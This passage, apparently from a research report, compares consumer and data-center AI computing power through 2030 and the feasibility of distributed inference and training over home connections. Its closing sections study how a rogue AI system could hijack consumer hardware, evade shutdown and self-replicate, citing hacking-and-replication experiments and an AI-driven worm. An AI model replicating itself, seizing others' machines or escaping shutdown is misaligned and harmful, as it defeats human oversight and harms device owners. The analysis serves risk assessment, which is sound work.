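The third scenario adds a surge in consumer hardware after memory prices fall. Phone sales return to 1.27 billion in 2029 and 1.35 billion in 2030. PC sales return to 270 million and then 280 million, and the share with an NPU rises to 70% and then 85%. New phones and PCs improve by 25% in each year, and the gaming card total grows 25% a year. The consumer pool then reaches 46 million, about 36% more than without the surge.

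This scenario keeps data-center spending flat because the most plausible cause of cheap memory is that data centers stop increasing their purchases. Epoch AI found that AI chips used over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory produced in 2025, so memory makers would have few other customers for that capacity.

| Scenario | Consumer pool in 2030 | Data-center pool in 2030 | Consumer share in 2028 | Consumer share in 2030 |
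|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued data-center growth | 34 million | 1,870 million | 7% | 2% |
| Data-center slowdown | 34 million | 270 million | 15% | 11% |
| Slowdown with consumer surge | 46 million | 270 million | 15% | 14% |

The consumer share falls in all three scenarios, but in the surge scenario it barely falls after 2028. If the same surge happened while data centers kept growing 2.5-fold, the consumer share in 2030 would still be only 2.4%.

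Continued growth at the current rate is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. To sustain it, spending would have to rise 1.9-fold a year, reaching almost 13 times its current level by 2030. AI capital spending is already almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI, so spending in 2030 would exceed a tenth of today's world output.

Memory is just as hard to reconcile with this scenario. If new accelerators kept today's ratio of memory to arithmetic speed, those sold in 2030 would need about 127 billion GB of high-bandwidth memory. Making it would take as much silicon as making 380 billion GB of ordinary memory, which is about 26 times the memory in all the phones and PCs sold in 2025. Either accelerators will have much less memory relative to their speed, or sales will grow more slowly than in this scenario.

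Given the limits on power, packaging and money, annual growth will probably be closer to 2-fold by the end of the decade. If sales double every year from 2026, the data-center pool reaches 900 million H100-equivalents in 2030 and the consumer share is just under 4%. This outcome seems more likely than any of the three scenarios.

How a slowdown affects each pool depends on its cause. A shortage of electricity would hold back data centers but not phones and laptops, which run on wiring that homes already have. A shortage of memory would hold back both, while a loss of investor confidence would hurt data centers and might help consumers.

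### Results by bandwidth and memory

The share falls on every measure, though its starting point and rate of decline differ. The bandwidth projection assumes that bandwidth rises by 8% a year in new phones and PCs, and that the total for gaming cards rises by 7%. Memory per phone and PC rises by only 3% a year because of the shortage, and gaming card memory by 5%. In the surge scenario, bandwidth improves by about 15% a year from 2029, and phones and PCs sold in 2029 and 2030 have twice as much memory as before.

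| Consumer share | End of 2026 | 2030, continued growth | 2030, slowdown | 2030, slowdown with surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 26% | 2% | 11% | 14% |
| Bandwidth | 51% | 4% | 23% | 26% |
| Memory | 79% | 11% | 47% | 60% |

Consumer devices could still have most of the world's AI-capable memory in 2030 but only 14% of the arithmetic speed. The figures for continued growth probably understate the consumer share of memory, since they rely on the implausible 127 billion GB.

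Consumer bandwidth grows 11% a year in the model, compared with 17% for arithmetic. For a rogue system running one copy of itself per device, the consumer pool therefore improves more slowly than in the headline figure, but it is also larger today relative to data centers than in that figure.

Epoch AI reports that data-center bandwidth has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the consumer share would fall much faster than in the table, but current growth is probably slower, because the reported rate describes a running total that started near zero in 2022. In the model, bandwidth grows only as fast as data-center arithmetic.

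### Which inputs matter most

The slowdown scenario is a convenient baseline for testing the inputs because its shares are large enough to compare. Each row changes only one assumption.

| Change to the slowdown scenario | Consumer share of arithmetic in 2030 |
|---|---|
| No change | 11% |
| Data-center sales grow 2.5-fold a year | 2% |
| Data-center sales double every year | 4% |
| Data-center sales stay at 29 million H100-equivalents a year | 19% |
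| Data-center chips last three years instead of five | 14% |
| Consumer chips improve faster (25% a year for phones and PCs, 15% for gaming cards) | 14% |
| Consumer chips improve more slowly (10% and 5%) | 9% |
| Twice as many capable phones | 14% |
| People keep phones five years instead of four | 11% |

The forecast of the share depends far more on data-center sales growth than on any other input. Plausible values for that growth change the share by a factor of ten, while the largest uncertainty on the consumer side changes it by less than a third. Better counts of phones and laptops would therefore do little to improve the forecast, although they would help a lot in estimating how much hardware a rogue system could find.

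The lifespan of data-center chips matters more in a slowdown than during rapid growth. When sales grow slowly, older chips make up much more of the total, so retiring chips after three years instead of five removes a quarter of the data-center pool.

### When the share would stop falling

The consumer share stops falling when both pools grow at the same rate. Through 2030, that rate averages about 17% a year for arithmetic, 11% for bandwidth and 7% for memory.

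Data-center computing is growing far faster than these rates, and slower sales growth wouldn't be enough to bring its growth down to them soon. The consumer pool grows about 15% in 2027. For data-center computing to grow at the same rate, companies could buy only about 8 million H100-equivalents that year, a drop of more than 70% from 29 million in 2026.

Flat spending doesn't stop the fall either. In the slowdown scenario, the data-center pool is still growing 37% a year in 2030, and its growth rate settles in the long run at 32%, the rate at which chips improve per dollar. Spending would have to shrink by about 11% every year to hold long-run growth to 17%.

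A crash in AI investment could do this for a year or two. Over a longer period, it would require either a lasting decline in demand for data-center AI or a sharp slowdown in accelerator design that didn't affect consumer chips. Such a slowdown isn't very likely, since Nvidia and AMD use similar designs in their data-center and consumer chips.

### Published estimates of both pools

Few published estimates cover both pools. Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, though their estimate covers only the United States and leaves out phones and game consoles. They argue that using idle laptops and desktops would add 30–40% to the country's usable capacity for running AI models.

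The estimate assumes 14 million H100-class accelerators at about 2,000 TOPS each, for a total of 28 billion TOPS. It also assumes 70 million AI-capable PCs averaging 150 TOPS each, for a total of 10.5 billion TOPS, or 37% as much.

The accelerator count looks sound, since applying the 72% American share to the 21 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 gives 15 million. The average of 150 TOPS per PC looks too high. About 40 million of the machines are Macs, and at least 10 million are ordinary laptops with an NPU. If these average 38 and 50 TOPS respectively, the 20–25 million machines with Nvidia RTX cards must average about 400 to bring the overall average to 150. The average gaming card in the Steam data delivers about 200 dense TOPS at 8 bits, so reaching that average requires sparse rates. With dense rates for the cards, the PCs would add about 24%.

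The published 37% figure is also going out of date quickly. The world's data-center pool grew about 2.4-fold in 2026. If American data centers grew at the same rate and the computing power of American PCs grew 30%, the figure would now be about 20%.

Dunnmon and colleagues also say that shifting easy questions to local devices would let the country answer two to four times as many questions. Most of that gain comes from using smaller models. In their calculation, the large cloud model needs 6.1 times as much arithmetic per question as the small local one, which can handle 88.7% of questions. But a data center could run the small model too. If questions were sorted perfectly, this would raise the data center's output about 3.9-fold, more than the 2.6-fold gain they calculate for perfect sorting with local devices. Local devices would still be useful, but only for the computing power they add.

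Shen and colleagues estimate that all phones sold from 2020 to 2024 have a combined speed of 9,278 exaflops, or billion billion operations per second. They equate 30 iPhones with one H100, which would make these phones equal to 156 million H100s. But they rate the H100 at 59.3 teraflops, its speed without the matrix circuits that perform nearly all AI computation. If we instead use the H100's dense 16-bit speed, and assume that phone graphics processors run twice as fast at 16 bits, the phones equal about 19 million H100s.

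Even 19 million is probably too high. The total includes every phone sold in those years, whether or not it is still in use. It also counts all 223 million Samsung phones sold in 2024 at about 3.4 teraflops each, as if the company sold only its most expensive models. These choices make the estimate closer to an upper bound, although Shen and colleagues call it a reliable lower bound.

Their growth figures are more useful. The combined speed of the phones sold each year rose from 817 exaflops in 2020 to 2,758 in 2024, or 36% a year, although phone sales were nearly flat. Much of that growth came in 2021, when the total doubled, partly because their figure for Apple's chips almost tripled. From 2021 to 2024, the total grew 19% a year and speed per phone grew 23% a year. That is near the top of the 10–25% range for chip improvement and a little above the model's 15%.

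Shen and colleagues separately estimate that computing power across phones, laptops and desktops grows 28% a year. If the whole consumer pool grew at that rate, it would reach 48 million H100-equivalents in 2030, slightly more than in the surge scenario. The consumer share would be 15% if data-center spending stayed flat and 2.5% if it kept growing.

The longest published trend covers all computing, not just AI. BCG Henderson Institute's *Computing Power Lessons* (2024) estimates that the world's total supply, including data centers, personal computers and phones, has grown about 60% a year since the 1970s. The two AI pools together grow 46% a year in the slowdown scenario and 93% a year if data-center sales double every year. A return to the historical pace would therefore be a severe slowdown for AI data centers, and the consumer share would still fall.

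Industry analysts' forecasts tend to cover electricity instead of computing speed. Futurum Group's *How Desktop AI Hubs Could Deflect Over 56.23 TWh* (2026) describes small home AI computers that would handle much of a household's AI work by 2035, including work for its phones and perhaps its robots. If the 56.23 terawatt-hours in the title is a yearly figure, it averages 6.4 gigawatts, or about 13% of the roughly 50 gigawatts that data centers would need to run all the AI chips sold through 2026. It would be a much smaller share of what data centers need in 2035, unless they had nearly stopped growing.

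Short-range forecasts of data-center growth have also been wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the world's AI computing power to roughly triple that year, as it had in 2025. Later sales and spending figures suggest it grew by a factor of 2.1 to 2.6. An error of that size repeated every year until 2030 would change the data-center total by a factor of two to four, more than the full effect of the consumer surge.

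## Estimating how much of the consumer pool could work together

Consumer devices together have a nominal arithmetic speed equal to that of about 18 million H100s. Perhaps only 0.5 to 5 million H100s' worth is usable for running separate copies of a small AI model, because many devices have too little memory, are switched off or in use, slow down as they warm up, or lack good software.

Much less of the consumer pool could work on a single task. Training one model over home internet connections could use perhaps 3,000 to 80,000 H100-equivalents, even if every suitable owner in the world took part.

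### From nominal to usable capacity

The estimate multiplies the nominal speed of each class of device by four discounts:

usable speed = nominal speed × share that can hold the model × share of time on and idle × share of speed sustained × software efficiency

The table below leaves out a fifth discount, network speed, because it hardly affects separate copies of a model. The table assumes a model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each, which takes 4 GB of memory plus a cache.

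**Memory.** Every gaming card in the count can hold this model, but a phone in practice needs at least 12 GB to do so. If 60% of the counted phones have 8 GB, 30% have 12 GB and 10% have 16 GB, which gives the 10 GB average assumed earlier, then 40% of them can hold the model.

A computer can run a model that doesn't fit in its memory, but slowly. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes software that runs a 1.5 TB model with only 25 GB of memory. Most of such a model has to stay on a storage drive. Even a fast drive reads only about 7 GB per second, so a model that needed 20 GB of weights from it for each token would take almost three seconds per token.

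*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) is more optimistic about memory. It calculates that a laptop-class Apple chip can run a 70-billion-parameter model at 10–11 tokens per second, and concludes that hardware no longer limits most business uses of AI. The speed is plausible, but the model needs 38 GB of memory, and few people own a computer with that much to spare.

**Hours on and idle.** These figures are guesses. A phone is available mainly while it charges overnight, and many laptops sleep when nobody is using them. Some people switch off their gaming desktops after playing, while others always leave them on. Owners of large-memory desktops often use them as small servers, so those machines probably run for more of the day.

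**Power and heat.** *LLM Inference at the Edge* ran the same 1.5-billion-parameter model 20 times in a row on several devices. An iPhone 16 Pro lost about 40% of its peak speed within three runs and settled at around 24 tokens per second. A Galaxy S24 Ultra lost about 15% and settled near 10. A gaming laptop kept a steady 132 tokens per second on battery, but its graphics chip drew only 34 of its rated 75 watts. The test used 12% of the battery in about six minutes, so a full charge would last less than an hour.

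**Software.** This discount compares each device with a data-center chip doing similar work, because data-center chips also fall short of their advertised speeds. Gaming cards do well because they run the same Nvidia software. Phones do worse. Of the five programs that *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* tested, one couldn't use the phone's NPU, and three relied on Qualcomm's closed software. The remaining program read prompts more than ten times slower than the fastest, so the low estimate for phones is 10%. Lower-precision arithmetic more than doubled the NPU's speed but made the models 5–21% worse at predicting text on a standard measure.

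| Class | Can hold the model | On and idle | Speed sustained | Software efficiency | Usable H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones with at least 8 GB | 30–50% | 10–30% | 60–85% | 10–80% | 11,000–620,000 |
| PCs with an NPU | 60–90% | 5–30% | 50–100% | 20–80% | 9,000–630,000 |
| Desktops with large unified memory | 100% | 30–80% | 90–100% | 50–90% | 14,000–72,000 |
| Gaming cards with at least 8 GB | 100% | 10–40% | 80–100% | 70–100% | 490,000–3.5 million |
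| Total | | | | | 520,000–4.8 million |

The low and high totals use the worst and best values, respectively, for every discount, so the true figure is probably well inside the range. The geometric midpoint is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the nominal pool. With 50 million H100-equivalents in data centers, using this midpoint instead of the nominal pool lowers the consumer share of the total from 26% to about 3%.

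Gaming cards make up more than 70% of the usable total in both the low and high estimates. Phones account for a third of the nominal speed but almost none of the low estimate, because their discounts are the largest and least certain.

Running a more capable model shrinks the pool much further. A 30-billion-parameter model needs about 16 GB at 4 bits, plus room for its cache, so it fits comfortably only on cards with at least 24 GB, large-memory desktops and some expensive laptops. Those cards supply about 10% of the arithmetic capacity of all gaming cards. After the same discounts, these cards and the large-memory desktops together provide 60,000 to 420,000 H100-equivalents.

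### Independent copies

Separate copies of the model suit scattered devices because each copy does all its calculations locally. A device can download the 4 GB model in a little over five minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. The copies can then cooperate by exchanging text. A 1,000-token report is only a few kilobytes, so even a slow home connection can send it almost instantly.

Under the table's assumptions, between 70 and 350 million devices could each be running a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model at any one time. In both the low and high estimates, most of these devices would be phones.

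That number overstates what the copies could do. A device running one copy uses very little of its arithmetic speed, so the H100-equivalents in the table apply only if each device handles many tasks at once. More copies also don't make any single copy smarter. A million small models can search a million documents in parallel, but they may still fail at a problem that none of them can solve alone.

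### One model split across homes

Machines in different homes could together run a model too large for any one of them by splitting its layers, as linked desktops do. Each token has to pass through every machine in turn before the model can start the next one.

If the chain has eight hops of 50 milliseconds each, the network alone adds 0.4 seconds per token, so one stream of text can't exceed 2.5 tokens per second, however fast the machines are. At that rate, an agent would need more than an hour to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before acting.

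When the model is generating text, the amount of data matters less than the network delay. If each token's intermediate result is 8,192 numbers of 16 bits, it takes up 16 KB, which a 20-megabit uplink can send in under 7 milliseconds. The amount of data matters more when the model is processing a prompt, because every token in the prompt has to cross every hop. A 10,000-token prompt produces 164 MB of data at each hop, which takes about 66 seconds to send. If every machine waited for the whole prompt, eight hops would take almost nine minutes. Sending the data in small pieces lets the machines work at the same time and cuts the total to a little over a minute.

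The best-known example is *Petals* (2022), a system that ran the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM at about one token per second on consumer graphics cards linked over the internet. *An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference* (2025) explains that the software picks the chain of machines that can run all the model's layers in the least time.

That speed is close to a simple estimate. At 8 bits per parameter, BLOOM needs about eight cards with 24 GB each. For each token, reading the weights would take the cards about 0.2 seconds in total, and eight 50-millisecond hops would add 0.4 seconds. The limit would therefore be about 1.7 tokens per second before any software overhead.

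Fewer hops help a lot. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) split a model between one RTX 3090 and one cloud chip, with a round trip of 78–85 milliseconds. One trip per token would limit this pair to about 12 or 13 tokens per second. Speculative decoding raises the limit because the local machine drafts several tokens and one trip can confirm them together.

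The largest open-weight models need far more hops. A trillion-parameter model at 4.25 bits would occupy about 25 cards with 24 GB each, so it could generate at most 0.8 tokens per second for one user. Phones that could each spare 4 GB would be far too slow, since the model would need more than 130 of them and take almost seven seconds per token.

Such a group could still produce a useful total of up to 80 tokens per second by running 100 tasks at once, if the caches fit. If 10–40% of the roughly 6 million cards with at least 24 GB were available at once, they could form 24,000 to 96,000 groups of 25. These groups would suit slow background work much better than tasks that need a quick response.

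Long chains also break easily. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports 607 departures over about five weeks in a training run with around 61 outside machines connected at a time, which implies an average stay of about three and a half days. A chain of 25 such machines would lose a member roughly every three hours, along with that member's part of the cache. Ordinary home computers would leave more often because people switch them off at night.

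### Why training is harder

During training, the machines have to keep the model's parameters consistent with one another. In the simplest method, called data parallelism, every machine holds a full copy of the model and trains on different text. After each step, the machines average the parameter changes they have calculated. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that chips in a data center do this several times per second.

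For a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, one set of changes takes 140 GB. A 20-megabit home uplink would need about 15.6 hours to send it:

140 billion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 20 million bits per second = 56,000 seconds

Training takes many thousands of steps, so this method is useless over home connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

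Machines can get around this by communicating less often. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), each group of chips trained its own copy of the model for many steps and then shared only the overall change. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, eight groups matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. If the 70-billion-parameter model's machines exchanged changes once every 500 steps, the 15.6 hours would average just under two minutes per step.

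The method works less well as more groups join. Epoch AI cites later tests in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. Extending that trend suggests that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing as a single data center to get the same result. No experiment has used nearly that many groups, so the factor of six is a rough guess.

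Machines can also compress their updates by leaving out small changes and storing the rest in fewer bits. Each machine records what it left out and adds it to later updates, so the information arrives late but isn't lost.

### Training runs over the internet

INTELLECT-1, from the company Prime Intellect, combined both methods to train a 10-billion-parameter model. It used up to 112 H100s in 14 groups. Each group trained for about 38 minutes and then spent about 8 minutes exchanging updates with the others.

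*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger training run, in which up to 20 participants at a time trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight B200 data-center chips could join. Every participant had to hold the whole model and its training data structures, which ruled out home computers.

Every 30 steps, the participants sent only 1 in every 64 changes, using 14 bits for each. This made each update 146 times smaller than one containing every change at 32 bits. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, with connections limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads.

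If those speeds apply to each participant, they don't fit the other figures. A compressed update is about 2 GB, which takes 143 seconds to upload at 110 megabits per second. Downloading updates from 19 other participants at 500 megabits per second takes about ten minutes. The times do fit if each of a participant's eight chips had its own connection at those speeds. A home with a single connection would therefore wait much longer than the published 70 seconds.

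Covenant-72B was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad exam with four-choice questions, compared with 65.6% for Meta's model. Another model trained over the internet, the 40-billion-parameter Psyche Consilience, scored 24.2%, about what random guessing would achieve. Covenant-72B is thus good evidence that data-center chips in different places can train a decent model together, but it isn't evidence about whether computers in homes could.

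### A training run on consumer cards

The run that Avraham and colleagues describe is the closest test of consumer hardware. Pluralis Research, which develops decentralized training, organized it in May and June 2026 and trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Over the course of the run, 330 outside machines took part at some point, most of them with consumer or workstation graphics cards.

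Pluralis divided the model into seven stages, each with several layers, and gave each machine one stage. Each stage was on several machines, so training could continue when a machine left. Machines with the same stage averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 steps in the background, so training didn't have to pause.

The stages also had to exchange intermediate results. Without compression, they would have sent 671 megabits across each boundary between stages for every batch. That takes more than three seconds at 200 megabits per second, while the median machine needed only about 0.3 seconds for its calculations. Pluralis built the model so that these results contained far fewer independent numbers, which cut the traffic about a hundredfold.

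The run reached 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster, measured in tokens per unit of advertised computing power, and the model learned almost as well as one trained in a single cluster. This is impressive engineering, but several details weaken it as evidence about ordinary homes:

- Participants needed a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of main memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second.
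- The median machine had 504 GB of main memory and a 703-megabit download speed. Few home computers have anything like that, so many of the machines were probably rented servers or workstations.
- About 22% of the cards were L40S cards, which Nvidia makes for data centers.
- Pluralis ran 44 machines of its own, compared with about 60 from outsiders at any time. Its machines handled all of the first and last stages, which had 30% of the computing power. If its other machines were as fast as the outsiders', Pluralis supplied a little under half of the total.

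Home upload speeds would be a particular problem. Pluralis estimated that each machine needed 113 to 186 megabits per second in both directions, two to three times the upload speed Epoch AI treats as typical. In Pluralis's tests, exchanges failed more often at 50 and 100 megabits per second than at 200.

The run was also small. Its machines had a combined advertised speed equal to about 40 H100s, and at 63% efficiency, about 26 H100s in one place could have done the same work.

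Distance seems to be a bigger obstacle than the consumer chips themselves. *Puro-2B* (2026) trained a small language model on RTX 5090s in a single cluster and kept them at about 73% of their peak speed, while Pluralis-8B averaged 24%. The two figures use different conventions, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Splitting practice from learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many machines than ordinary training. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and the developers adjust the model toward the attempts that worked. Machines can attempt problems separately, so most of the work resembles running independent copies of the model.

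*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on a 32-billion-parameter model. Volunteers' machines generated answers, and a central cluster trained the model on them. Generating the answers took roughly four times as much computing as training on them. The volunteers had a mix of hardware, including some full H100 servers.

Each new version of the model was 62 GB, and the central cluster took an average of 14 minutes to send it out. Downloading it over a 200-megabit home connection would take 41 minutes, by which time the cluster would have nearly finished two more versions. The model was also too big for any single gaming card. Volunteers couldn't compress it to 4 bits, because the system that checked their work for cheating would have detected the change.

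The score on a set of competition math problems rose only slightly, from 76.6% to 78.8%, and the score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that the starting model had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that the method works over the internet, but it gives little evidence of how much a distributed project could improve a weaker model.

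The largest runs of ordinary training from scratch compare as follows. Each operation count is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, except the count for Pluralis-8B, which is a reported figure.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Data-center chips |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Not stated by Lidin and colleagues |
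| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Data-center chips |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | Mostly consumer and workstation cards, many probably in servers |

### How much home hardware could train together

The requirements for Pluralis-8B can be used to estimate the usable pool for training. Cards with enough memory make up about 10% of gaming cards' total arithmetic capacity, or roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate assumes that 5–30% of their owners have connections that reach 200 megabits per second in both directions. It keeps the earlier discounts for idle time and heat, and replaces the software discount with the 63% efficiency that Pluralis measured.

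Gaming cards then supply between 2,200 and 66,000 H100-equivalents, and large-memory desktops add 850 to 15,000. Phones and most laptops add nothing because they don't have enough memory. The high estimates total about 80,000, well below the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus data center in March 2025.

Projects so far have attracted a tiny fraction of the possible hardware. Requests to join the Pluralis-8B run came from only 612 internet addresses. The largest volunteer computing project has been Folding@home, which simulates proteins. At its peak, it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to Epoch AI, or about the speed of 2,500 H100s. Protein simulation needs more precise arithmetic than AI, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that volunteers would supply far less than the totals above.

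### How far decentralized training could grow

Epoch AI expects decentralized training to grow a lot but not to catch up with the leading companies this decade. At the end of 2025, the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest training runs of any kind. But their computing had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the largest runs overall. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years.

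Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because projects would struggle to gather enough chips. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could do 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about as many as it took to train GPT-4. A more generous comparison is Bitcoin, whose miners own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold and that the fast growth could last three to six years.

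The last step of the estimate, that growth could last three to six years, looks wrong unless growth slows. At 20-fold a year, decentralized runs would grow 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8 years. Even in the best case, 5,000-fold growth, the leading runs would grow almost 100-fold over the same 2.8 years, leaving decentralized runs about 20 times smaller. This strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralized runs won't catch up.

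The runs that finished in 2026 also suggest slower growth. Epoch AI estimated that the largest earlier runs used up to 6 × 10²³ operations, so a 20-fold increase would mean a run of about 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were both far smaller than that. A larger run could be under way, but these two results make the 20-fold trend a poor basis for a forecast.

Neither comparison provides much information about homes. Folding@home gave each computer its own piece of work, so it is a good guide to how much hardware could run independent copies of a model, but it overestimates how much could be used for training. Bitcoin miners are mostly businesses with specialized machines that can't run AI models. They show that payments can bring together a lot of hardware, but not that the hardware would be in people's houses. Epoch AI also counts idle data-center chips as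 part of the potential supply.

Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* accepts that internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data center, but argues that no basic technical obstacle prevents decentralized training. The company has a commercial interest in this view, though its 2026 training run supports it.

Avraham and colleagues add that larger models should make communication easier. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the calculations within each stage, so each unit of work needs half as much bandwidth. The benefit is limited because consumer cards can hold only a few layers of a very large model, which means more stages and more hops between them. New participants also have to download more data before they can start.

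Better methods would help large companies as well as small projects. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how one company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen data centers thousands of kilometers apart. The company would own all the chips, choose identical ones and pay for fast private cables, so it would lose much less to slow connections than a network of homes would.

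## Judging what the comparison means for rogue and defending AI systems

Consumer devices' share of the world's AI computing power will probably fall from about a quarter in 2026 to a few percent in 2030, while their combined power roughly doubles. Whether this is good news depends on what a rogue AI system would need the hardware for.

### Share and threshold

On the share reading, the danger depends on the fraction of computing power outside legitimate control. This reading fits threats in which rogue and defending systems compete. For example, if a rogue system searches for software flaws to exploit while defenders search for the same flaws to fix them, the side with more computing power will usually find more of them first. Data-center growth then helps defenders, as long as they control the data centers.

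On the threshold reading, the danger depends on whether a rogue system can find enough hardware to keep running or to do some particular harm. It doesn't need more computing power than Google to run a fraud campaign, for example. More consumer hardware can therefore be dangerous even as its share of total computing power falls.

Both readings can be right about the same world. Suppose a rogue system gets 1% of the usable consumer pool of about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and defenders devote 1% of data-center computing to stopping it. Suppose also that some serious harm takes 20,000 H100-equivalents. If the consumer pool grows 17% a year and data-center sales double every year, the result is:

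| | End of 2026 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue system, H100-equivalents | 16,000 | 30,000 |
| Defenders, H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 9 million |
| Defenders' advantage | 31 to 1 | 300 to 1 |
| Enough for the harm? | No | Yes |

The defenders' advantage grows almost tenfold, but the rogue system still crosses the threshold during 2028. Whether the harm then happens depends on how well defenders can use their extra computing power to prevent it.

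The example also understates the risk by keeping the threshold fixed. If better methods halved the computing needed every year, the threshold would drop to 1,250 H100-equivalents by 2030, and the rogue system would have 24 times what it needed. Better methods would account for a 16-fold gain, and extra hardware for less than a twofold one. For anyone worried about thresholds, small models are therefore more important to track than device sales.

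*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the same split for training. A given result costs less each year because hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get more efficient. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This fall in cost has an "access effect", in which more people can reach a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", in which each budget buys better performance. The biggest spenders therefore stay ahead even as more people gain access to older abilities.

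Pilz and colleagues think the leaders could use their better models defensively, such as by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But they note that a lead shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling, and that biotechnology may favor attackers even when defenders have better models. In such cases, a fall in consumer hardware's share of computing power offers little protection.

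### How much hardware a rogue system needs

METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described the threat early on in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, drawing on METR's work, lists what such an agent has to do: earn money, acquire computers, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt when something blocks it.

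*The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the required ability at completing software tasks that take weeks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take about 2 hours and 17 minutes. More recent METR data suggest the length of task a model can complete at that rate doubles roughly every four months. At that pace it would have reached about 37 hours by December 2026, close to a working week, and one or two more doublings would bring it to several weeks.

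Early in 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that models couldn't reliably complete key steps of replication, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. A system that breaks into computers doesn't face those checks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested that route by telling models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. An open-weight model with 27 billion parameters copied itself in 16 of the 48 attempts it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, which had to copy a different model, succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 6% for a version released nine months earlier. In another test, after a single instruction, the 27-billion-parameter model spread through a chain of three more machines in under three hours.

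These servers were easy targets because each had one simple flaw, no defenses and a data-center chip, and the instructions named the server to attack. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable graphics processors would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

They also say that consumer hardware could achieve the result, because the model is below Epoch AI's size limit for an RTX 5090. That seems plausible, but they ran the model on a chip with 80 GB of memory. Failed runs often ended because the model ran out of room for its working text, and the RTX 5090's 32 GB would leave less.

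*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) provides further support. Its experimental worm sustained itself on a contained network by running a small open-weight model on computers it had taken over.

A more doubtful review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), rates the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. That rating is based on two studies from 2025. In one, a model copied itself to a machine it could already access. The other tested the necessary skills separately and found that models fell short. The newer experiments address part of this criticism by combining the steps, but they don't address the main criticism, that nobody has shown replication continuing against realistic obstacles such as defenders trying to stop it.

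If the ability exists, small-scale harms need very little hardware. Puri estimates that ten V100s, data-center chips from 2017, could exceed the computing needs of every criminal campaign in the study, including voice-clone scams and social media botnets. Ten V100s have about the arithmetic speed of six RTX 5090s. The consumer pool could shrink by 99% and still be far more than enough for harms of this size.

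So hardware growth matters less on the threshold reading than it first appears. The world passed the lowest thresholds years ago, and at those levels a rogue system is limited by its ability and its access to machines. Growth matters for harms that take thousands of chips, or for running large numbers of capable copies. In *ai 2027 rogue replication timeline*, an online discussion of a fictional scenario, one participant argues that models near human level would be too large for a rogue population to exceed a few million copies. This is one person's judgment, and the limit would rise as smaller models improved.

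### Would owners notice?

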